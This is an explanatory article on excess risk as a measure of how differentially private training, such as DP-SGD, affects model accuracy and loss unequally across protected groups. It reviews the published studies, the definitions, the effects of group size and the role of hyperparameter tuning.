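# Excess risk as a measure of how differentially private training harms protected groups

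## Private training and the groups it can harm

Differentially private training methods fit a machine learning model to sensitive records while limiting what the model can reveal about any one person in them. This protection reduces the model's performance, and the reduction can be larger for some groups of people than for others. One way to measure the reduction is excess risk, which is the expected loss of the privately trained model minus the loss of a model trained without privacy on the same data. Researchers compare excess risk between groups to see which are harmed more.

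Training data needs protection because large neural networks memorise parts of it. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) cite working attacks that extract memorised examples from language and image models, and others that detect whether a particular record was in the training set. Differential privacy is the best-established defence. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau already use it, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

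### Classifiers, loss and protected groups

A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a label. Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021) use lending as their example in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*. The features X are details such as an applicant's education, credit score and loan amount. The label Y records whether the applicant defaults, and a protected attribute A records a trait such as gender or ethnicity. Applicants with the same value a of A form a protected group, and D_a is the part of the dataset D that holds their records. In this setting, the classifier does not receive A as an input when it makes a prediction.

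The classifier's output depends on its parameters θ, a list of numbers. Training adjusts them using a loss function ℓ, which measures how wrong each prediction is. Cross-entropy, a common choice for classifiers, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 2.30 when it is 0.1. Unlike accuracy, which only counts right and wrong answers, the loss also depends on how confident the model was.

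Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the parameters that give the smallest average loss on the n training records:

min over θ of L(θ; D) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(Xᵢ), Yᵢ)

Here f_θ is the classifier with parameters θ. If group a has n_a records, the average loss equals the sum over groups of (n_a/n) · L(θ; D_a), so a group with 2% of the records carries 2% of the weight. A model can therefore reach a low average loss and still do badly on that group, even without a privacy mechanism.

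### What differential privacy guarantees

Let M be a randomised training procedure that takes a dataset and outputs a model. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

For an individual, D is the dataset with their record and D′ is the dataset without it. Including the record changes the probability of any conclusion an observer might draw from the released model by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small probability δ that practitioners usually set below 1/n. The factor is 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.72 at ε = 1 and almost 3,000 at ε = 8.

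That last figure looks alarming, and values of ε between 1 and 10 are typical in practice. Berrada and colleagues concede that at ε = 8 the guarantee is close to meaningless against an attacker who only has left to determine whether one known person's record was included. It protects better against an attacker who knows less. An attacker choosing among at least 18 equally likely candidates cannot reliably pick the right one.

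The definition of differential privacy does not require accuracy or mention groups. A procedure that ignores the data and returns useless random parameters satisfies it for every ε and δ. Each person gets the same bound on disclosure regardless of group, but no assurance about how well the model will work for people like them. A private model can still learn patterns that many records share, because removing any one record leaves those patterns in place. Patterns found in only a handful of people are harder to learn privately, so Berrada and colleagues see a possible tension between strong privacy guarantees and accurate learning about small subgroups.

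### Output perturbation and DP-SGD

Output perturbation trains a model without privacy and then adds random noise to the finished parameters. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2009) gives an algorithm for this. The noise has to be large enough to mask the largest change that any one record could have made to the parameters, which has a simple bound for convex, regularised losses.

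The losses of neural networks are not convex. For these models the usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes as the standard technique for private deep learning. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent draws a small random batch of records, computes the gradient of the loss (its derivatives with respect to all the parameters), and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. It repeats this thousands of times. One step of DP-SGD runs as follows:

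1. Draw a random batch B of training records.
2. For each record i in the batch, compute a separate gradient gᵢ.
3. Clip each gradient to the clipping bound C, by multiplying gᵢ by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖), where ‖gᵢ‖ is the gradient's norm, or length.
4. Sum the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σC, drawn independently for each parameter.
6. Divide the noisy sum by the number of records in the batch, which gives ḡ.
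7. Update the parameters: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηḡ, where η is the learning rate.

Suppose C = 1 and the batch holds two records, with gradients of norm 0.5 and 5. The multiplier for the first is min(1, 1/0.5) = 1, so its gradient stays the same. The multiplier for the second is min(1, 1/5) = 0.2, which shrinks its gradient to norm 1. Clipping therefore reduces the second record's influence on the parameter update from ten times that of the first to twice.

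Private training has to clip each gradient before summing them. The practical guide *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) explains that a limit C on each gradient bounds the influence of each record, so noise in proportion to C is enough to mask any one record. Limiting only the average would not bound each record's influence, because one very large gradient could still dominate the average's direction. Computing the gradients separately is also the slowest part of the computation.

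The length of the noise vector added at each step grows with the number of parameters. For a network with 431,000 parameters, σ = 0.8 and C = 1, it is typically about 525 (0.8 × √431,000), while the sum of a batch of 256 clipped gradients has a length of at most 256. Training can still make progress because the noise takes a fresh random direction at every step and largely cancels over thousands of steps, while the gradients tend to point in similar directions.

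Every training step reveals a little information, and an accounting procedure adds up the total. By Berrada and colleagues' rule of thumb, ε grows roughly as |B|√T/(σn) over T steps, so longer training and larger batches weaken privacy, while more noise or more data strengthens it. The clipping bound C does not appear in the expression because the noise scales with it. Changing C therefore leaves ε the same, although the resulting model may be very different. Values of σ may not be directly comparable across studies, because some papers use σ for the whole standard deviation of the noise, which here is σC.

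### The 2019 finding

Researchers had long accepted that private models are less accurate. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed that the loss is uneven, and most later work on the subject starts from their paper. They trained models with and without differential privacy on several tasks, most of which had one group or class much smaller than the rest. For the private models, they aimed for ε below 10, with δ = 10⁻⁶.

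| Task | Model | Groups | ε | Effect of private training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from face photos | ResNet18 image network, 11 million parameters | 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces | target below 10 | Accuracy fell more on darker-skinned faces |
| Age from face photos | ResNet18 | 72 combinations of age, gender and skin colour in 60,000 photos | target below 10 | Accuracy tended to be lower on the smaller combinations |
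| Sentiment of tweets | LSTM text network, 4.7 million parameters | 60,000 tweets in Standard American English, 1,000 in African-American English | 3.87 and 8.99 | Near-perfect on Standard English; a much larger drop on African-American English |
| Species in nature photos | Inception V3 image network, 27 million parameters | 8 classes, from 1,119 to 20,574 images | 4.67 | Close to the non-private model on large classes, much worse on small ones |
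| Next word in Reddit posts | LSTM, 10 million parameters | 80,000 users, by size of vocabulary | above 10 | Worse for moderate vocabularies, similar for large ones, much better for very small ones |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small image network, 431,000 parameters | 500 images of "8", about 6,000 of each other digit | 6.23 | "8" fell from 97% to 77%; "2" fell from 99% to 98% |

In the age task, the classes on which the non-private model was already weakest lost the most, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues described as "the poor become poorer." Reptiles were a fairly small class in the species data, yet both models did well on them, so class size alone did not explain the harm. In the Reddit task, the users who gained wrote mostly emojis and symbols. Preprocessing had replaced these with a single placeholder, which made the users' next "word" trivial to predict.

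Bagdasaryan and colleagues report exact accuracies by group only for the digit experiment, which is also their most controlled. They chose "8" because the non-private model confused it most often with other digits, and cut its training images from 5,851 to 500. They compared it with "2", which the model rarely mistook for an "8". Accuracy on the two digits differed by 2 percentage points without privacy and by 21 with it, and almost all of the change came from "8". Accuracy on "8" was 93% with either clipping or noise alone, and fell to 77% only when both were used. Longer training did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but raised ε.

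The evidence about people is less exact than these results on digits. The paper presents its results on faces and tweets as charts. Berrada and colleagues later put the gap in the face experiment at about 12%, but the same summary gives about 2.5% for MNIST, which is hard to reconcile with 77% against 98%, so the figure for faces also deserves some caution. The tweet experiment was partly artificial, because the researchers made the task easier by adding to 90% of the tweets an emoji that revealed both the sentiment and the dialect. The stronger evidence is that the direction of the effect was much the same across quite different tasks and models.

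### Later results

Private training can widen accuracy gaps even when no group is a tiny minority. This complicates an obvious reading of the 2019 paper, that privacy harms small groups because they are small. In *Neither Private Nor Fair* (2020), Farrand, Mireshghallah and colleagues trained a smile detector on celebrity photos in which men made up 30% of the data. Even at a loose ε of 16.2, private training added 5.1 percentage points to the accuracy gap between women and men. The strictest setting, ε = 1.15, sometimes produced the smallest gap of all the private models, apparently because the classifier had become inaccurate for both groups.

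Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) report in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* that other follow-up studies also found the effect with balanced groups. In their survey, *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks*, Fioretto, Tran and colleagues (2022) say the belief that unbalanced data causes the disparity is often incorrect. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), a theoretical analysis, still lists imbalance as a source, along with gradient clipping and differences between the groups' features.

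Some studies do not find that private training widens the gaps between groups, or find it only in certain cases. Berrada and colleagues pre-trained large image models on non-sensitive pictures, then fine-tuned them privately on chest X-rays. They measured the gaps between demographic groups in AUC, which scores how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. At ε = 8 the gaps were no larger, overall, than in comparable non-private models. The private models also performed nearly as well as the non-private ones. Demelius and colleagues tested six datasets, giving the private model the training settings that had worked best without privacy. The accuracy gap grew on four of them and the AUC gap on four, but the two sets differed. Whether privacy appeared to harm a group therefore depended partly on the measure, since only the accuracy gap widened on the Adult income data and only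 the AUC gap widened on a dataset about employment.

### Separating the cost of privacy from what was there before

Measuring how much privacy harms a group requires comparing the group's results under the private model with its results under a non-private one. The private digit classifier gets 23% of the eights wrong and the non-private one gets 3% wrong, so privacy added about 20 percentage points of error. When the data describe people, the share of error that exists without privacy can be much larger. Chest X-ray models trained without privacy already underdiagnose some underserved patients, so a hospital that looked only at its private model might blame privacy for a failure that ordinary training had produced.

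Private training can do the most harm to a group that still has the higher accuracy. Suppose it lowers one group's accuracy from 70% to 69% and another's from 95% to 85%. The first group still has lower accuracy, but nearly all of the harm from privacy fell on the second. A measure of that harm has to separate the loss privacy caused each group from the loss the group would have had without it.

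## Defining a group's excess risk and the gap between groups

Excess risk measures the harm from privacy by subtraction. Tran and colleagues define the excess risk of group a as

R_a = E[L(θ̃; D_a)] − L(θ*; D_a)

They call it "excessive risk", as many later papers do. The symbols mean the following:

- L(θ; D_a) is the average loss, on group a's records, of the model with parameters θ.
- θ* is the non-private baseline, the parameters that minimise L(θ; D), the average loss on everyone's records.
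- θ̃ stands for the parameters that private training produces. They are random, because private training adds noise and DP-SGD also draws random batches.
- E is the expectation over that randomness. It averages over all the models that private training could produce from the same dataset, weighting each by its probability.

The population excess risk R has the same form, with the whole dataset in place of the group's part:

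R = E[L(θ̃; D)] − L(θ*; D)

A positive R_a means that private training raises the group's loss on average. R_a averages over the randomness in private training, so it describes a training method applied to a dataset, not a single model. If a bank trains one private model, the group's loss under that model may be higher or lower than the expected loss.

The baseline θ* is the model that minimises loss on the full dataset, not on group a alone. The original notation is somewhat ambiguous on this point, but Fioretto and colleagues state it in their survey. Suppose a group's loss is 0.30 under the pooled baseline, 0.45 on average under private training, and 0.20 under a model fitted to that group alone. Its excess risk is 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15. Using the group's own best model as the baseline would give 0.25, but 0.10 of that would come from sharing a model with other groups rather than from privacy.

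Excess risk has the same units as the loss. For cross-entropy, private training multiplies the geometric mean of the correct label's probability, taken over records and training runs, by e^(−R_a). An excess risk of 0.15 multiplies that mean by 0.86, and one of 0.69 halves it.

### An older measure of utility, split by group

Researchers had long used excess risk to rate private training methods on whole datasets. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate used an early form of it in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2009), which gives an algorithm for output perturbation. They added a regulariser, a penalty on large parameters, to the training loss and proved a limit on how far the private model's penalised loss could exceed the smallest possible one. For a fixed penalty and number of parameters, the limit is inversely proportional to the square of nε, so doubling either the number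 of records n or ε divides it by four. The limit holds with high probability over the noise, whereas the later definition of excess risk takes an average.

Bassily, Smith and Thakurta use the expectation in their 2014 paper, *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*. They measure a method by its "expected excess empirical risk" on the dataset where it does worst, taking the expectation only over the method's random choices. For convex (bowl-shaped) losses of limited steepness, they show that a noisy form of gradient descent has an excess risk of order √d/(nε), where d is the number of parameters. They also prove that no private method can do substantially better on every dataset. Their published figures are n times larger because they sum the records' losses instead of averaging them.

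*Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization Revisited* (Wang, Ye and Xu, 2018) uses the same expected difference to compare output perturbation with methods that add noise to the gradients or to the training objective. The paper also extends this measure to non-convex losses whose gradient stays large wherever the loss is well above its minimum.

All of this work measures the harm from private training with one number for the whole dataset, and a small average can hide a large harm to a small group. Suppose R is 0.09 and no group gains from privacy. A group with 10% of the records could then have an excess risk as high as 0.9, if everyone else's were zero. Tran and colleagues kept the two models from the older definition but evaluated them on each group's records separately. This shows how much private training harms each group, and it requires no extra training, only a group label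 for each record.

### Comparing groups

Tran and colleagues compare each group with the population. Their excess risk gap is

ξ_a = |R_a − R|

The paper defines pure fairness as ξ_a being zero for every group, and its goal is a private classifier that makes the largest ξ_a as small as possible. It also assumes that the training method is designed to keep R low, which rules out closing the gap by making the model worse for everyone.

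Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, compare two groups directly. Their pairwise gap is

R_a,b = |R_a − R_b|

They make the same comparison in accuracy. The accuracy cost of privacy for group a, which they call its "privacy cost", is

π_a = acc(θ*; D_a) − E[acc(θ̃; D_a)]

where acc is the share of the group's records that a model classifies correctly. The subtraction runs the other way because higher accuracy is better, so a positive π_a again means harm. The matching gap is π_a,b = |π_a − π_b|.

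Accuracy cost is a special case of excess risk. Let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one (the 0/1 loss). A model's average loss is then 1 minus its accuracy, and the definition of R_a becomes

(1 − E[acc(θ̃; D_a)]) − (1 − acc(θ*; D_a)) = π_a

The two differ in practice because researchers usually train with a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, so θ* minimises that loss and may not maximise accuracy.

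Names, symbols and losses vary between papers, so a reader comparing results has to check both the formula and the loss. Tran and colleagues use "excessive risk gap" for ξ_a, while Esipova and colleagues use it for R_a,b. Tran and Fioretto (2023), in *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models*, use ξ for the largest difference in excess risk between any two groups. They study PATE, in which models trained on separate parts of the private data vote on labels, and a final model learns from the noisy vote counts. Their theory covers differentiable losses, but their experiments use the 0/1 loss, so the "excess risk" in their charts is a difference in accuracy.

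Esipova and colleagues report both versions for ordinary DP-SGD, averaged over five runs. They trained one model on handwritten digits at ε = 5.90, with "8" cut to about 1% of the training images. They trained another at ε = 2.49 to classify the gender of people in celebrity photos, where the groups were photos with and without eyeglasses.

| Group | Accuracy, non-private | Accuracy, private | π_a (points) | Loss, non-private | Loss, private | R_a |
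|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit "2" | 98.0% | 89.0% | 8.9 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Digit "8" | 84.3% | 26.3% | 57.9 | 0.32 | 2.56 | 2.24 |
| Photos without eyeglasses | 95.8% | 86.5% | 9.3 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Photos with eyeglasses | 89.7% | 74.0% | 15.7 | 0.24 | 1.34 | 1.10 |

(Rounding explains why π_a is sometimes 0.1 away from the difference between the two accuracies.)

The pairwise gap in excess risk is 1.63 for the digits and 0.61 for the photos. In accuracy, the gaps are 48.9 and 6.4 percentage points. Both measures show the same group harmed more in each task, but they differ in how uneven the harm is. Private training reduced accuracy about 6.5 times as much for "8" as for "2", but increased loss only 3.7 times as much. For the photos, the disparity is larger in loss, with a ratio of 2.2 against 1.7 in accuracy.

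### How group size enters the gap

The population excess risk is the average of the groups' excess risks, weighted by their shares of the records. To see this, let p_a = n_a/n be group a's share, and suppose every record belongs to exactly one group. Recall that the average loss L(θ; D) is the sum over the groups of p_a · L(θ; D_a). This holds for the baseline θ* and for every possible private model θ̃, so it also holds for the expected private loss. Subtracting the baseline's equation from the private one gives

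R = Σ p_a · R_a

With two groups, p_a + p_b = 1, and so

R_a − R = R_a − p_a·R_a − p_b·R_b = p_b·(R_a − R_b)

Taking absolute values gives ξ_a = p_b·|R_a − R_b| and ξ_b = p_a·|R_a − R_b|. Each group's gap to the population is therefore the pairwise gap multiplied by the other group's share, and the two gaps add up to the pairwise gap.

Suppose group a has 90% of the records and an excess risk of 0.05, while group b has 10% and an excess risk of 0.45. The population excess risk is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.09. Group a's gap to the population is 0.04, group b's is 0.36, and the pairwise gap is 0.40. The table compares this case with two others that have the same pairwise gap.

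| Case | p_a, p_b | R_a, R_b | R | ξ_a | ξ_b | R_a,b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority harmed more | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Groups of equal size | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.05, 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Majority harmed more | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.45, 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

Private training harms each group as much in the second case as in the first, but the largest ξ falls from 0.36 to 0.20 because the groups are now equal in size. A study of a balanced dataset can therefore report a smaller ξ than a study of an unbalanced one, even if the harm to each group is the same in both.

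In the third case, privacy harms the majority nine times as much as the minority, yet the values of ξ are the same as in the first case. When two groups differ in both size and excess risk, the smaller one always has the larger ξ because it has less weight in the average. A large ξ for a minority is therefore not evidence that privacy harmed the minority more. Comparing the harms requires the signed values R_a and R_b, which a study should report alongside any gap.

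With more than two groups, the formula becomes ξ_a = (1 − p_a)·|R_a − R_rest|, where R_rest is the excess risk of everyone outside group a, treated as a single group. A single ξ_a of zero is then weak evidence of equal treatment. If three equally large groups have excess risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, then R is 0.2 and the middle group's gap is zero, although the other two groups differ by 0.2. The pairwise gaps are all zero exactly when every ξ_a is zero.

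The shares have to come from the data used to measure the losses. If "8" makes up 1% of the training images but 10% of the test images, its weight in R is ten times larger on the test images. Even if each digit's excess risk is the same in both sets, R and every ξ_a can then differ between them, though the pairwise gaps stay the same.

### When excess risk can be negative

On the training data, R cannot be negative if θ* is the true minimiser of the pooled loss L(θ; D). Every model that private training might produce then has a pooled loss at least as high as the baseline's, so their average loss is at least as high too.

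A single group has no such protection against negative values, because θ* is a compromise between groups and may not be the best model for any of them. At the minimum of the pooled loss, the pooled gradient is zero. With two groups, this means

p_a·g_a + p_b·g_b = 0

where g_a and g_b are the gradients of the two groups' average losses. Unless both are zero, they point in opposite directions, so a small change in the parameters that lowers one group's loss raises the other's. If private training tends to move the parameters in a direction that favours group a, as clipping can, R_a may be negative.

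The other group's excess risk must then be high enough to keep the weighted average at or above zero. If a majority with 90% of the records benefits slightly, with an excess risk of −0.02, the remaining 10% must have an excess risk of at least 0.18, a harm at least nine times as large as the majority's benefit.

Reported values of R can still be negative because the argument's conditions often fail in practice. Training a neural network rarely finds the true minimum, so a private run might end with a lower loss than the baseline. The argument also does not apply to new records, or to accuracy when the baseline minimises some other loss.

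A regulariser can also make the excess risk R negative. Tran and Fioretto choose θ* to minimise the loss plus a penalty, but leave the penalty out when they compute excess risk. A private model with a higher penalty than θ* may then have a lower loss. Wang and colleagues include the penalty in both places, which keeps R from going negative. Once the models are fixed, this choice doesn't affect the gaps between groups, because the penalty depends only on the parameters and including it adds the same amount to R and to every R_a.

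### Reasons for using this measure

The main reason to use excess risk is that it removes the disparities that existed before privacy. Rearranging the definition shows how:

R_a − R_b = (E[L(θ̃; D_a)] − E[L(θ̃; D_b)]) − (L(θ*; D_a) − L(θ*; D_b))

The first bracket is the difference between the groups under private training, and the second is the difference under the baseline. In the eyeglasses experiment, the private model's loss was 0.74 higher on photos with glasses (1.34 − 0.60). The non-private model's loss was already 0.13 higher on those photos (0.24 − 0.11), so private training added 0.61 to the gap. For the digits, the same calculation gives 1.89 − 0.26 = 1.63.

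Other studies test whether the private model by itself meets a fairness condition, such as equal true positive rates across groups. This does not separate the disparity that privacy adds from the disparity already present without it. The excess risk gap is also limited, because a gap of zero shows only that privacy added the same loss to each group. Esipova and colleagues warn that biased data collection can still make both the private and non-private models discriminatory, and they advise checking the finished model separately.

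Smoothness is another advantage. Accuracy on a fixed set of records changes only when some prediction flips from right to wrong or back, so a small enough change in the parameters usually leaves it the same, and its derivatives carry no useful information. A loss such as cross-entropy responds to every small change. Esipova and colleagues accordingly describe the loss version as "more amenable to analyzing the causes" of unfairness. Let Δ = θ̃ − θ* be the change that privacy makes to the parameters. When Δ is small, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

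R_a ≈ g_a · E[Δ] + ½·E[Δᵀ H_a Δ]

where g_a is the gradient of group a's loss at θ*, and H_a is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The first term is large if privacy shifts the parameters, on average, in a direction that raises the group's loss. The second depends on how far the parameters move in either direction and on how sharply the group's loss curves. Two groups that share the same private model can have different excess risks because their gradients and curvatures differ. DP-SGD may end far from θ*, where this approximation is poor, so Tran and colleagues expand the loss around the current parameters at each training step instead.

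Tran and Fioretto use the same ingredients to limit the gap under PATE. For convex losses whose gradients do not change too abruptly, they prove that the largest difference in excess risk between groups is at most

2·G·E[‖Δ‖] + ½·β·E[‖Δ‖²]

where G is the length of the longest group gradient and β is the largest of the groups' limits on curvature. If the private and non-private parameters coincide, the limit is zero. As an upper limit, it cannot show that a gap exists, but it does identify changes that should keep one small. In their experiments on credit card data, a stronger regulariser moved the private parameters closer to the baseline and narrowed the gap, at some cost in accuracy.

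The approach also works for changes unrelated to privacy. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) applies a similar measure, "excessive loss", to pruning, which deletes some of a network's parameters to make it smaller. It traces the uneven harm to differences in the groups' gradients and Hessians. By contrast, *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* derives an upper bound on each group's test loss under DP-SGD without subtracting a non-private baseline, so a high bound does not by itself show that privacy is responsible.

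Because excess risk was already the usual measure of utility, older results about whole datasets also apply to groups. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta proved that for some datasets every private method has an expected excess risk of at least order √d/(nε), up to a ceiling set by the scale of the loss. Since R is a weighted average of the groups' excess risks, at least one group in such a dataset must have an expected excess risk at least that large, whichever private method is used.

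## Choosing the baseline and the performance measure

The definition of excess risk doesn't specify which non-private model to use as the baseline, how to measure performance, whether to use an absolute or relative scale, or which records and groups to compare. Each of these choices can change the size of the reported gap, and some can change which group appears to be harmed more.

### From an exact minimiser to a trained model

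Tran and colleagues define θ* as the exact minimiser of the pooled loss. For a convex problem such as logistic regression, a standard solver can get extremely close to it. Training a neural network isn't guaranteed to get that close, so experiments replace θ* with the model that a non-private training run produces. That model depends on hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs (passes over the data).

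A weak baseline makes the harm from private training look smaller. In the digit experiment by Esipova and colleagues, private training lowered accuracy on "8" by about 58 percentage points, from a non-private accuracy of 84.3%. Measured from the 97% that Bagdasaryan and colleagues had reached without privacy, the same private model's loss would be about 71 points. The two studies trained different networks, so this doesn't show that either baseline was wrong. But a reader should check that the non-private model is about as good as expected for the task before trusting the difference.

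### The same settings or separately tuned ones

One option is to train both models with the same hyperparameters and add clipping and noise to only one of them. This isolates the effect of clipping and noise on that training procedure, so it suits experiments on the causes of a gap. But the shared settings usually come from the non-private model and may work badly for private training. If so, part of the measured harm comes from settings that a competent user of DP-SGD would have changed.

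The other option is to tune each model separately and compare the best with the best. This answers the question "What does an organisation give up by requiring privacy?" The result is more relevant to a decision about deployment, but it no longer isolates clipping and noise, because the two models may also differ in size, training time or optimiser. (Using settings tuned for the private model in both runs is also possible, but it handicaps the baseline and so tends to understate the cost.)

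There is good evidence that reusing settings can distort the comparison. Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, privately fine-tuned pre-trained models over a grid of clipping bounds, batch sizes and learning rates. No single combination of clipping bound and batch size worked best in every case. Stronger privacy worked best with smaller batches and, contrary to earlier theory, a larger clipping bound. Weaker pre-trained models and harder datasets also tended to need larger clipping bounds. Using one setting for every case lowered overall accuracy and did the most harm to difficult examples and the classes with many of them.

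If a study plots the gap between groups against ε with a fixed clipping bound, the curve partly shows how badly that bound suits each level of privacy. The mismatch does the most harm to the groups with the hardest examples.

### A group's own best model

A third possible baseline is the best model for the group alone. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, use it to judge models that have to work on several populations. They call the resulting difference regret: a model's expected loss on a population minus the lowest loss that any available model achieves there. If θ_a* is the model that minimises group a's own loss, the group's expected regret under private training is

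E[L(θ̃; D_a)] − L(θ_a*; D_a) = R_a + (L(θ*; D_a) − L(θ_a*; D_a))

The bracketed term is the extra loss a group incurs from sharing a model with other groups, so a difference in regret between two groups mixes the effect of sharing with the effect of privacy.

Agarwal and Zhang prefer regret to plain loss because regret excludes the loss caused by noise that no model could predict. In their example, each model always guesses the same number, either 0.3 or 0.6, and is scored by squared error. In one population the true value is always 0.1. In the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so even the best possible guess, 0.5, has a loss of 0.25.

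| Guess | Loss, steady population | Loss, noisy population | Regret, steady | Regret, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

Someone who minimises the worst loss picks 0.6, because 0.26 is less than 0.29. Someone who minimises the worst regret picks 0.3, which is nearly as good as 0.6 for the noisy population and far better for the steady one.

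Excess risk removes the same noise without needing a separate model for each group. Suppose the two populations are groups of equal size, the non-private model predicts 0.3 (which has the lower pooled loss), and private training moves the prediction to 0.6. The private model's losses are almost equal, at 0.25 for the steady group and 0.26 for the noisy group. Their excess risks are 0.21 and −0.03, so private training harmed only the steady group and slightly helped the noisy one. Their regrets are 0.21 and 0. Regret can't show the noisy group's gain because no model can have a lower loss on a group than that group's own best model.

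Regret can also set an unreasonable standard. Agarwal and Zhang describe two populations and a choice between two models, one with losses of 0.5 and 0.9 and the other with losses just above 0.5 and 0.4. Minimising the worst regret selects the first model, because a third model has zero loss on the first population, so the tiny difference there decides the choice. They warn that overfitting could create such cases in practice. A model fitted to a group of 50 people might memorise them and reach a training loss near zero, which no shared model could match. The group's own best model is a more sensible baseline for deciding whether the group should have a separate model.

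### The dispute over tuning

Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy*, argue that much of the reported disparity came from reusing settings tuned for non-private models. They used five datasets of personal records covering income (Adult and ACS Income), employment (ACS Employment), bar exam results (LSAC) and rearrest (COMPAS). They searched over network depth, learning rate, batch size, optimiser and other settings, and kept those with the highest overall AUC in cross-validation. They then compared a tuned non-private model, a private model with the same settings, and a private model with its own tuned settings. Disparity was the difference between the highest and lowest AUC among groups defined by combinations of sex and race, averaged over ten runs.

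| Dataset | Overall AUC: non-private / private, reused settings / private, tuned | AUC gap: non-private / private, reused settings / private, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.91 / 0.85 / 0.90 | 0.13 / 0.22 / 0.18 |
| ACS Income | 0.89 / 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.25 / 0.35 / 0.22 |
| ACS Employment | 0.88 / 0.81 / 0.87 | 0.34 / 0.31 / 0.21 |
| LSAC | 0.83 / 0.78 / 0.80 | 0.04 / 0.04 / 0.06 |
| COMPAS | 0.69 / 0.53 / 0.69 | 0.12 / 0.13 / 0.08 |

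Tuning recovered most of the lost performance on four of the five datasets. The tuned private model also had a smaller gap than the non-private one on three datasets, but a larger gap on Adult and LSAC.

Some of these gaps are measured on very few people. On the employment data, the non-private model's lowest AUC was 0.60, for Native Hawaiian women, of whom the paper lists only 16 in the test set. Their AUC under the tuned private model was 0.86. But that model's accuracy for them was 0.8636 in all ten runs, which matches 19 correct predictions out of 22 and is impossible with 16 people. The study may have tested its models on different splits of the data, in which case some of the improvement could come from the different test records.

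Demelius and colleagues tested the claim on six datasets with ε = 5 for every private model. Four datasets contained personal records, and the other two were the celebrity photos (CelebA) and the handwritten digits with about 90% of the eights removed. Each comparison involved two groups. They tried up to 128 combinations of settings for the non-private model and 384 for the private one, which also needs a clipping bound. For the "untuned" private model, they reused the best non-private settings but picked the best of three clipping bounds, so it was a fairly generous version of the usual practice.

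They measured gaps in accuracy, AUC, and AUC-PR. AUC-PR is the area under the precision-recall curve and mainly reflects how well a model finds the positive cases. The table gives the accuracy gaps in percentage points. Its last two columns cover all three measures and count only statistically significant changes.

| Dataset (groups) | Accuracy gap: non-private / private, reused / private, tuned | Gaps that privacy widened with reused settings | Of those, gaps that tuning narrowed |
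|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 11.3 / 12.0 / 11.8 | Accuracy | Accuracy |
| LSAC (sex) | 2.0 / 2.2 / unclear | AUC-PR | AUC-PR, back to the non-private level or better |
| COMPAS (sex) | 4.9 / 11.5 / 2.7 | All three | All three, back to the non-private level or better |
| ACS Employment (difficulty seeing) | 0.8 / 0.5 / 0.7 | AUC, AUC-PR | None |
| CelebA (eyeglasses) | 5.4 / 9.1 / 9.3 | All three | AUC, AUC-PR |
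| Digits ("2" and "8") | 8.8 / 33.4 / 36.3 | All three | AUC-PR |

(For LSAC, the detailed results give a tuned accuracy gap of 9.2 points, while the summary marks it as an improvement on 2.2. A misplaced decimal point would explain the conflict.)

Private training with reused settings widened 13 of the 18 gaps. Tuning narrowed eight of those 13 and brought four back to the non-private level or better. Three of those four were on COMPAS, where the untuned private model was only 55% accurate on a nearly balanced task, compared with 65% for the non-private and tuned private models, so tuning there mostly repaired a model that had barely learned anything. On the photos and digits, tuning raised overall accuracy without reducing the accuracy gap.

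The choice of clipping bound alone can determine the size of the accuracy gap. On the employment data, the private model with reused settings had a gap of 0.5 points and an overall accuracy of 83% under the best clipping bound, compared with 8.8 points and 66% under the worst.

Demelius and colleagues also reanalysed the published results of the earlier study. By their tests, reused settings had significantly widened the AUC gap on only two of its five datasets, Adult and ACS Income, and tuning had removed the extra gap only on ACS Income. However, each test compares five models with five others, without correcting for the large number of comparisons, and a significant result may be small, like the 0.7 points on Adult.

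Tuning the private model is worth doing because it improved overall performance on every dataset in both studies, but it doesn't reliably remove the disparity. The more optimistic study tested only tabular data and says its results may not carry over to images or text. Demelius and colleagues found that the accuracy gap on the photos and digits stayed well above its non-private level after tuning.

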